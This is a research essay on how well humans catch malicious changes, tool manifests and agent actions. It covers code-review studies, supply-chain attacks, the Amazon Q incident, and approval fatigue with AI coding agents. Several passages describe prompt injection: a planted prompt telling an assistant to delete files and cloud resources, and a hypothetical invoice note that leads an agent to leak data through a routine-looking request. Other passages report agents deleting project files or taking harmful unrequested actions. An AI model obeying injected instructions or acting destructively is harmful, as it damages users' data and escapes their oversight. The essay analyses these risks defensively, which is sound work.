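Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* notes that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the change. This complicates the claim that reviewers miss defects because of fatigue. SmartBear's full account, which the post discusses, also reports a sharp decline after about an hour, but a constant rate suggests that time was the main constraint. If reviewers find a similar number of defects every hour, doubling the code without allowing more time will leave more defects undiscovered, even if the reviewers aren't tired.

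The evidence on speed is similarly ambiguous. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Reading slowly may have helped them find defects, but finding defects may also have slowed them down, since discussing a defect takes time. SmartBear did not assign reviewers to different review sizes or speeds, and it took its defect counts from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same people through a long session, with comparable flaws at the beginning and end. The Cisco study supports giving reviewers enough time, but it does not establish when they become tired.

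A lesser-known result from the Cisco reviews is more relevant to tool manifests. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added commentary to guide the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the commentary. Conley finds it more plausible that the commentary made reviewers less inclined to object. The published summaries don't show which of them is right. A tool description is also an author's explanation, but SmartBear's conclusion would not apply to a malicious author, who has no wish to correct the problem.

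### More code for each reviewer

AI coding tools have recently created something close to a natural experiment on review load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled.

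The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

If these percentages are applied to the growth in volume, people were still commenting on about 70% more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, and the AI reviewers may have made some points that people would otherwise have raised. Even so, people probably did not give the additional changes the same attention.

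This had no visible effect on the share of changes that developers reverted, or undid after they were merged into the shared code. AI-written changes also weren't followed by disproportionately many bug fixes from the same authors in the next two weeks. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

Reverts are an especially poor measure of security. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than repair it. They may notice a crash the same day, but a missing permission check doesn't affect honest users and can go unnoticed for years. When developers discover such a flaw, they may fix it with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. The study also ended in April 2026, when the volume was at its highest, so many of the changes had had little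 time to cause problems.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared changes in the same open-source projects. Among accepted changes, 79.0% of those people wrote with an AI agent had no comment or review from anyone except the author and automated accounts, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI. People with no existing code in the project received the least feedback when they used AI and a good deal when they didn't. The researchers suspect that people used AI for easier tasks, but they did not test this.

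He and colleagues found no such neglect within their company. AI-written changes were as likely to be reviewed by a human as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another analysis in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

But more comments don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Of the agent-written changes that received any review, 58% were reviewed only by AI agents. According to the paper, maintainers may also inspect a change without commenting, so the 79% that Gao and colleagues found may include changes that someone read.

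The number of changes may affect review more than whether AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, the share of changes reviewed by people was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those without detectable AI use.

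A tool whose code is open for others to inspect can still include code that only its author has read, and so can the software packages it depends on. Even among changes written without AI, about one in five in the projects that Gao and colleagues studied was accepted without a visible response from a second person.

### Predictions for manifests under heavy load

If submissions to a registry grow faster than its staff, reviewers will probably continue to read about the same number of manifests closely and approve most of the rest quickly. The overall hit rate would then fall even if nobody became worse at close reading. Let *c* be the share of harmful manifests that reviewers read closely, *h₁* their hit rate when reading closely and *h₀* their hit rate when reading quickly:

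overall hit rate = *c* × *h₁* + (1 − *c*) × *h₀*

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of harmful manifests when they read closely and 10% when they read quickly. If the share they read closely falls from 39% to 21%, as the share of changes with human comments did in the company above, the share of harmful manifests they catch falls from about 26% to 18%. The 50% and 10% are invented, but reviewers will catch a smaller share whenever they read fewer manifests closely and close reading works better than quick reading.

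The registry might not notice even if it counted approvals, complaints and removed tools, because a tool that secretly copies data while doing its advertised job gives users little reason to complain. A low number of removals, like a low number of reverts, would be little evidence that reviewers were catching problems.

Reviewers who read quickly should still catch some tool descriptions with an obvious warning sign, such as a request for a private key, much as Chromium OS reviewers caught dangerous functions. They will more often miss attacks they can recognise only by knowing what the tool's code does or how it affects other tools. Assigning a tool's updates to the same reviewer could help, since reviewers who knew a file's history caught more vulnerabilities, but it would not help with an unknown publisher's first submission.

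None of this evidence supports a specific limit on the number of manifests a person can review in a day, and the Cisco limits on lines of code don't translate into one. If the main problem is too little time per manifest, as the Cisco results suggest, breaks will help less than giving each reviewer fewer manifests.

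## Malicious changes that reached human reviewers

The evidence so far comes from unintentional mistakes and imitations of them. A few deliberate attacks on software projects are documented well enough to show who could have read the harmful change, what they saw and what exposed it.

Review can fail to stop an attack in three ways, which accounts of these attacks often don't distinguish: a reviewer reads the harmful text and misses the harm, nobody reads it, or a reviewer reads one text while users receive another. Only cases in which somebody read the harmful text are evidence about reviewers' attention, because closer reading would not have stopped the other attacks.

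### Deliberate flaws sent to the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainers of the relevant part, who discuss it on a public mailing list and decide whether to apply it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used this process to test whether maintainers would accept patches that fixed a small problem but created a security flaw. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to code). *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* concluded that the attack was practical.

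The maintainers' replies, included in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the "Hypocrite Commits" Paper* (2021), allow a more exact verdict. The disclosure lists five patches sent under two invented names, "George Acosta" and "James Bond". One was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to be harmful, but the researchers had misjudged it and the patch was valid. Each of the other three had a real flaw that made the kernel release an object, such as a piece of memory, that it would later use or release again.

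The first flawed patch was presented as a fix for a memory leak in the text console. The maintainer Jiri Slaby rejected it about seven hours later because it reminded him of an almost identical patch by someone else. That patch had passed review in 2019, and maintainers later reverted it because it created the same flaw.

The second change was to a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware. Dan Carpenter replied within five hours, pointing out a different bug in the same function and asking for its error handling to be cleaned up. He did not mention the planted flaw, but following his advice would probably have removed it, because the kernel would then have printed its error message before releasing the device rather than after.

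Miquel Raynal replied to the third patch after six days. He suggested gathering its three new lines in one place but did not notice that the driver already released the same object elsewhere, so a patch revised as he suggested could have had the same flaw. The next day "James Bond" wrote that the patch was meaningless and withdrew it.

Maintainers therefore identified the planted flaw in only one of the three patches, although none of the three entered the kernel. The difference between rejecting a patch and finding its flaw explains much of the later dispute. *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (Sharma, 2021) quotes the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers, which reported in May 2021 that maintainers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended. *Linux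 Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* (2021), a Slashdot post, reproduces a more precise summary by the Linux news site LWN, which noted that maintainers sometimes rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted bugs.

The Board was right about the outcome but overstated how attentive the reviewers were. An attacker can answer an objection to untidy code by sending a neater version, which Wu and Lu did not try. Maintainers might have found the flaw in that version, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

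Wu and Lu's own account of their success is weaker. They wrote in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020) that they pointed out the bug as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and that in all three cases maintainers confirmed they would not proceed. The emails in the disclosure show no such exchange. The only patch a maintainer approved was the one that turned out to be valid, and Herbert Xu approved it by replying that he had already applied it. "George Acosta" then asked only whether the order of two lines mattered, and Xu said he didn't think so. If that patch had been harmful, the researchers would have had to ask Xu to remove it.

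The study is also tiny. One detection in three attempts is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Derek Jones objected on his blog, The Shape of Code, that three patches were too few for any meaningful statistical analysis.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they had experimented on the kernel community without its consent and wasted its time. Lu explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout. The experiments in which a few sentences about security greatly improved detection suggest that a warning would have changed the result. Companies face the same difficulty when they send their staff fake phishing emails, and deal with it by getting a senior manager's approval in advance. A registry could test its reviewers in the same way.

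The affair also produced a false alarm. In April 2021, another developer at the university posted faulty patches based on the output of an experimental analysis tool. The senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman took them for more sabotage, stopped accepting the university's patches and called for a fresh review of its earlier work. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that 39 of 435 earlier commits still needed repair, but that the reviewers found no malice in any of them. The Board's report thanked 85 developers for this work, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

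All 39 had passed an ordinary review. Some of the problems may have become apparent only later, but people who reread the patches with suspicion evidently found problems that had been missed the first time. Suspicion helped much less in judging intent, because honest patches of poor quality looked like an attack, and the actual hypocrite commits had looked like a newcomer's clumsy work.

Maintainers review trusted colleagues' work less closely. When Wu, writing under his own name, asked in August 2020 about the risk of malicious contributors, Kroah-Hartman replied that everyone makes mistakes and everyone's patches need checking. But he added that maintainers accept whole batches of changes from trusted colleagues: "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". He trusted these colleagues to return and fix their errors, not to avoid errors altogether. This is sensible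 for a project with about 4,000 contributors a year, but an attacker who becomes a trusted colleague may face less review than a stranger with a three-line patch.

### event-stream and the stranger who took over

The attacker in the event-stream case gained control of the package by emailing its author, Dominic Tarr. event-stream was a JavaScript package on npm, the language's main registry, and 3,931 other packages relied on it. Tarr had not used it for years. In 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed it over, as he explained in a comment quoted in eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*. right9ctrl could then publish new versions without anyone's approval, and Tarr could no longer publish any.

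The order of events affects what a reviewer could have seen. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), right9ctrl first made some innocuous changes. On 9 September he added a dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream that event-stream would download and use. It was harmless at the time. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code, and from then on anyone who installed the September release of event-stream received that version automatically.

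A careful person who inspected both packages in September would therefore have correctly found nothing wrong. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) describes the version that right9ctrl added on 9 September as the malicious one, but Snyk's more detailed timeline puts the malicious version 26 days later.

Few people were in a position to read the October version. npm had negligible resources for reviewing its nearly one million packages, according to Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)*. GitHub notified 62 users of changes to event-stream, but the harmful change was in flatmap-stream. Anyone who looked up flatmap-stream's source on GitHub would have found harmless files, because the attacker had added the malicious code only to the package on npm, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. The case provides no evidence that anyone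 read the malicious code and missed the danger.

Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* that manual vetting was inadequate for the scale and complexity of the dependencies in modern applications. That is a fair conclusion about the amount of code, but not about how well people read it.

The code targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and was designed to steal the keys of accounts that held more than 100 bitcoin. Copay's developers unknowingly shipped it in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0. They first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that several did.

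People discovered the attack because the malicious code used an outdated encryption function, which caused a programming tool called nodemon to print a warning. The developer Jayden Seric reported the warning on 29 October without knowing its cause. Three weeks later, another user traced it to the attack, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk counted about eight million downloads and thought that without the warning the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time.

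### XZ Utils and a more patient attacker

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022, other accounts, which many investigators believe belonged to the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, from 2023, published some of the releases.

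In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on servers through their remote-login service. Collin and the packagers who prepare software for Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora could have reviewed these releases, but a maintainer's changes did not need a second person's approval. Most of the backdoor was in data files that nobody would ordinarily read. The part that activated it was only in the release archives that packagers downloaded, so someone who read every change in the project's public source repository would not have seen it.

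Some people did see a symptom of the backdoor. Richard Jones, who worked on the Fedora package, later recalled that Jia Tan had spent several weeks urging him to adopt the new version. The two had also worked together to remove a testing tool's error message, which turned out to be caused by the backdoor. Jones had no particular reason to doubt a maintainer who was helping him fix a bug. His experience is closer to a failure of human judgement than anything in the event-stream case, although he misread a symptom, not the malicious text.

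Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor while measuring the speed of his own software. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

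### Amazon Q and a malicious prompt

The text in the Amazon Q incident was much more like a poisoned tool description. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant, and its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had been installed almost a million times. In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the extension's public source code, with plain-English instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon published the altered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

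According to Amazon's security bulletin, the company's automated build system exposed an access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to insert the prompt directly, and the release process included it automatically. Some news reports said that Amazon had accepted the attacker's pull request (a formal proposal to change the code), which suggests a careless reviewer, but nothing in Amazon's account indicates that a person read and approved the prompt. An order to delete everything would have alarmed almost any reader, so the incident is better evidence that no one reviewed the change than that someone reviewed it poorly.

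According to Amazon, a formatting error stopped the prompt from running, so there was no odd behaviour to investigate. Outside security researchers alerted the company, which then found the change, withdrew the release and published a clean version.

### Attacks that leave no record

All of these cases are known because somebody discovered or confessed to them, so they are a poor sample of attacks in general and exclude those that were never noticed. The event-stream attacker used an outdated function and the XZ attacker's code slowed down logins, which led to their discovery. A more careful attacker might have avoided these mistakes, and the attack could still be running today. This suggests that the known cases make review and later detection look better than they are.

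Attacks that reviewers stopped are also missing, which has the opposite effect. Successful attacks are investigated and written about at length, but a maintainer who rejects a stranger's malicious patch because it is untidy or unnecessary seldom learns that it was an attack. If Wu and Lu had never revealed what they were doing, the mailing list would show only three unremarkable rejections. Raynal's last message to "James Bond", for example, was "Ok that's fine, thanks anyway!"

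Wu and Lu tried to calculate a catch rate from the kernel's records of accidental flaws between 2015 and 2020. They divided the number of use-after-free flaws that maintainers blocked by the total number blocked or discovered after merging. The rate was 56.6% for their comparison group and 19.4% for flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. They describe these rates as upper bounds because some merged flaws remain undiscovered, but that holds only if their search found every blocked flaw. The Chromium studies show how easily a search of review records can miss blocked flaws. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, if the search was equally thorough for both kinds of flaw.

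We can't use such records to calculate how often reviewers catch deliberate attacks. But they show that in many well-known "review failures", no reviewer read the harmful text, so blaming all of them on careless reading would exaggerate how much closer reading could help.

### Predictions for trusted publishers and new versions

People who approve tools will probably look less closely at a manifest from a publisher they trust. Jia Tan benefited from this kind of trust. In Chromium OS, reviewers caught more vulnerabilities if they had often exchanged reviews with the author, but familiarity can help a reviewer find a colleague's honest mistakes and still make her less likely to suspect him of sabotage.

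A good reputation may also belong to someone who no longer controls the tool, as Tarr's did after he gave event-stream away. Attackers can also fake some signs of a good reputation. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 important projects on GitHub and found contribution workflows open to abuse in 85.9% of them. It also identified 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim in order to take credit for other people's past work. A registry that verifies a publisher's account checks who controls the name, but a new owner can inherit both the name and its history. Registries could remove some of this advantage by treating a transfer of ownership like a first submission, if they learn of the transfer.

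Approval of one version will be weak evidence that the next is safe. The September release of event-stream became dangerous without any change to its own code, because one of its dependencies changed. An MCP server's dependencies can change in the same way, and content binding would detect this only if it covered the server's program and everything it downloads, as well as the manifest. A user can't arrange that coverage for a server that runs on the publisher's machines.

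Many malicious tools that pass approval will probably be discovered through what they do, if they are discovered at all. Freund noticed that logins were half a second slower, and Seric noticed a warning. Neither was reviewing the malicious code. Users of agent tools may have fewer such clues, because a server on someone else's computer can copy a user's data without slowing down the user's machine or printing a warning on it. Logs of what the agent sends to each tool would give an investigator something to examine, but somebody would still have to notice an odd entry and look into it.

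## Rare threats and repeated prompts

Most of the code review experiments gave each participant a single change with at least one flaw in it. A person who approves tools or agent actions deals with a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless. This should lower the hit rate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare and stop reading requests that have always turned out to be fine. Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly with pictures, and security researchers have studied ignored requests mainly with software warnings, so neither body of work transfers directly to tool manifests.

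### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage, for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Fleck and Mitroff replicated the effect two years later in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Their 20 participants looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person judged 1,400 pictures and knew roughly how often to expect a tool. Half of the participants could correct their previous answer. Those who could not missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in half of the pictures, and 31% when they appeared in 2% of the pictures.

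Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such results, separates two causes of a miss. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence that a tool is present, and that the viewer reports a tool when the evidence passes a threshold. A viewer may miss a tool because pictures with and without tools look much alike, or because the threshold is so high that a half-noticed tool doesn't reach it. The theory estimates both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

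*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means that the viewer is better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. A higher *c* means that the viewer is more reluctant to report a tool. For the ten participants who could not correct their answers, the formulas give these values:

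| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | Ability to tell pictures apart (*d′*) | Reluctance to report a tool (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The participants could tell the pictures apart equally well in all three conditions but became much less willing to say they had seen a tool. The match in *d′* is partly luck, because each false alarm rate is based on only about four to seven mistaken reports.

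A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report them by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their ability to tell items apart differed by 0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few studies used target rates below 1%, which are common in real screening.

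Reluctance doesn't account for every miss. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect as "largely, but not entirely" a change of threshold. People also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

If nearly every item is harmless, most suspicions are wrong, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set a high threshold for objecting. This becomes a problem when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does when a tool steals a private key. Instructions or incentives might persuade reviewers to object more readily, but they would then reject more harmless tools too. To catch more attacks without rejecting more harmless tools, reviewers need better evidence, such as what the tool's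 code does.

Feedback also affects the threshold. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where participants learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. In a road-hazard test, the effect appeared only when participants received feedback. People who approve agent tools seldom learn that they have missed something, so many laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and the miss rate still tripled, perhaps because they had told participants how rare the targets would be. An approver could form the same expectation after months without a known attack.

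*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect with email instead of pictures and found that attacks were more likely to succeed when they were rare. The paper describes a "prevalence paradox" in which people become less prepared for the remaining attacks as an automatic filter removes more of them. It also considers whether an attacker could create this condition deliberately. On a tool registry, a scanner that removes most malicious submissions could likewise leave human reviewers less prepared for the rest, and an attacker could worsen the problem by submitting many harmless tools first.

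Reviewers may be more likely to miss an attack when its type is rare, as well as when attacks in general are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. A reviewer who regularly sees crude requests for passwords might still miss a kind of poisoned description that turns up once in several years.

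### Attempts to improve detection

Researchers have had limited success in helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007, including having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly and adding other targets that appeared often. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Rewards may help too, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they reduced the effect of low prevalence.

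Fleck and Mitroff had better results with a simpler method, which let half of their participants press a key during the next picture to reverse their last answer. When tools were rarest, these participants initially missed 27% of them, but only 10% after corrections. Many of the extra misses were therefore slips by people who had noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. This explanation suits quick decisions like theirs, which took less than three seconds per picture on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it explained the errors of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A user who clicks "Allow" out of habit is closer to the participants, while a registry reviewer reading a manifest is closer to the radiologists.

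Airports use a remedy that resembles the bursts of common targets. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that this makes threats more frequent and gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack. It also lets the airport measure each screener's hit rate, which ordinary screening can't do. At many airports, EU rules require anyone who falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

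Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the inserted threat images, and earlier studies reported between 80% and 90%. These scores may be a poor measure of how well screeners detect real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. One possible reason for the difference is that screeners can recognise an inserted image as a test.

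To find out how often the images look artificial, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, like a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. The researchers concluded that the system still serves its purpose, but warned that screeners might learn to look for the faults instead of the threats.

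The evidence that inserting test images helps screeners catch real threats is mostly indirect. Real threats at airports are too rare for a convenient before-and-after comparison, so the argument relies on laboratory evidence that frequent targets and feedback lower people's thresholds for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case. The evidence is stronger for using test images to measure screeners than to improve detection, and the same would probably be true for a registry that planted test manifests.

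### Warnings people stop reading

Rare targets are hard to find even when people look for them, and many people stop looking when software keeps prompting them. Researchers call this habituation, a decline in response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence.

Phone apps provide an early parallel to agent tools. Felt and colleagues studied Android permissions in 2012, when Android showed users the permissions an app requested before they installed it. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of this research, users paid limited attention to the permissions and had limited understanding of them. A larger or brighter prompt may attract attention, but it won't help a user who doesn't know what a permission allows.

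*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a large field study of the warnings browsers display before opening a suspicious page, gave a more hopeful result. It showed that warnings could still influence people in everyday use and that their design made a difference. However, most users see these warnings only occasionally and can usually go to another site instead. An approval prompt may appear dozens of times in an afternoon, and it blocks a task the user has just given the agent. Good wording may not be enough to keep people's attention under those conditions.

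### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and says users can develop "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check, which gives Anthropic a reason to emphasise the prompts' weaknesses.

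A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. One user rejects all five, along with 25 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. Another rejects the same 25 harmless requests but none of the harmful ones. The first approves 97.0% of requests and the second 97.5%, although their hit rates are 100% and zero. As in code review, telling these users apart usually requires planted items.

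Anthropic supports its interpretation by noting that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate for plans shows that the same product can get users to object. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, and users who have corrected a plan should have fewer objections to its individual steps.

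Users' settings are more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users had a rule that covered every command, and another 43% had allowed a program such as Python to run any script, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so those users had no prompt to misread. Some may have been working in an isolated environment where that was reasonable, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

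Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, and a language model graded the severity, so differences in the work or in the flagging could explain some of the gap. Still, manual approval did not prevent all serious damage.

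### What users say about their habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

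In the survey, 76.6% of participants said they took more care with requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people do behave this way, unusual requests may still attract some attention. But these answers are self-reported, and the earlier eye-tracking experiment found little sign of the closer reading that many participants described. People who volunteer for a study of permissions may also care more about the subject than most users do.

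Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant permission for read-only actions. This is worrying for tool approval because reading is enough to begin a theft, as when the poisoned adding tool made an agent read a private key. Many respondents would refuse if they knew what the agent was about to read, since 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. An attacker can exploit this with a request that looks like ordinary reading and doesn't make clear what is in the file.

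Salerno and colleagues argue that an agent that learns from its user shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Otherwise, a week of inattentive clicking could lead to a lasting permission.

### Approval in reports of damaged files

Public reports of problems can show whether these habits matter in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that an attacker might use. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290, the agent's model to 168, and the software around it to 218. Many reports had several causes.

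Of the 105 reports, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not give users the information they needed; six reports fall in both groups. In a typical uninformative prompt, the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine but runs whatever the file contains, so rereading the prompt would not reveal the danger.

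The researchers had no category for users who saw a clear prompt and approved it without thinking. Such cases may be rare, or people may be unwilling to admit to them in public. The reports, like the accounts of attacks on software projects, leave out most of the harm that people prevented. Much of the trouble they do record came from prompts that users had switched off or could not interpret, so closer attention would solve less of the problem than the phrase "approval fatigue" suggests.

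People turn prompts off for understandable reasons. Zhong and colleagues describe users who face hundreds of prompts in a session. They also describe software that keeps asking to run a blocked command outside its protected environment until the user disables the protection. One user of the coding assistant Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

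Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a system that holds back the agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts the user mainly when the agent tries to open something sensitive. Like Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, it gives people a chance to catch a mistake after their first response. This can save a deleted file, but it can't undo the agent sending a password to a stranger.

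### Choosing which requests to show

Habituation should be worst where prompts are most frequent. A user may install a few tools in a month but approve hundreds of calls to them in a day, so the hit rate for calls will probably fall further than the hit rate for installations, and be lower late in a long session than at the beginning. Registry reviewers are less likely to stop reading manifests altogether, because it is their job, but after a long run of harmless submissions they will probably want stronger evidence before they reject one.

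Software that handles some requests automatically could make either problem better or worse, depending on which requests it removes. A scanner that blocks obvious attacks makes harmful items rarer among those people review, as in Sawyer and Hancock's paradox. A filter that allows clearly safe requests has the opposite effect. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and the filter allows 960 of the harmless ones without asking, the user sees 40 prompts and the base rate of harmful requests rises from 0.2% to 5%. The user then has fewer prompts to tire of and more reason to read each one, provided the filter doesn't also let the harmful requests through.

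## Experiments on people approving agent actions and tools

Since 2025, researchers have run controlled experiments in which people decide what an agent may do or which data its tools may have. These experiments come closest to directly testing the predictions from code review, although most concern single actions, not the tools a user might install. Some also recorded how often people refused harmless requests, which most code review experiments did not.

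### What the approval prompt shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier has planted instructions in a note. The agent follows them, copies the individual invoice lines into `report.csv`, and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who sees only this request can't tell that it breaks the rule about summary totals.

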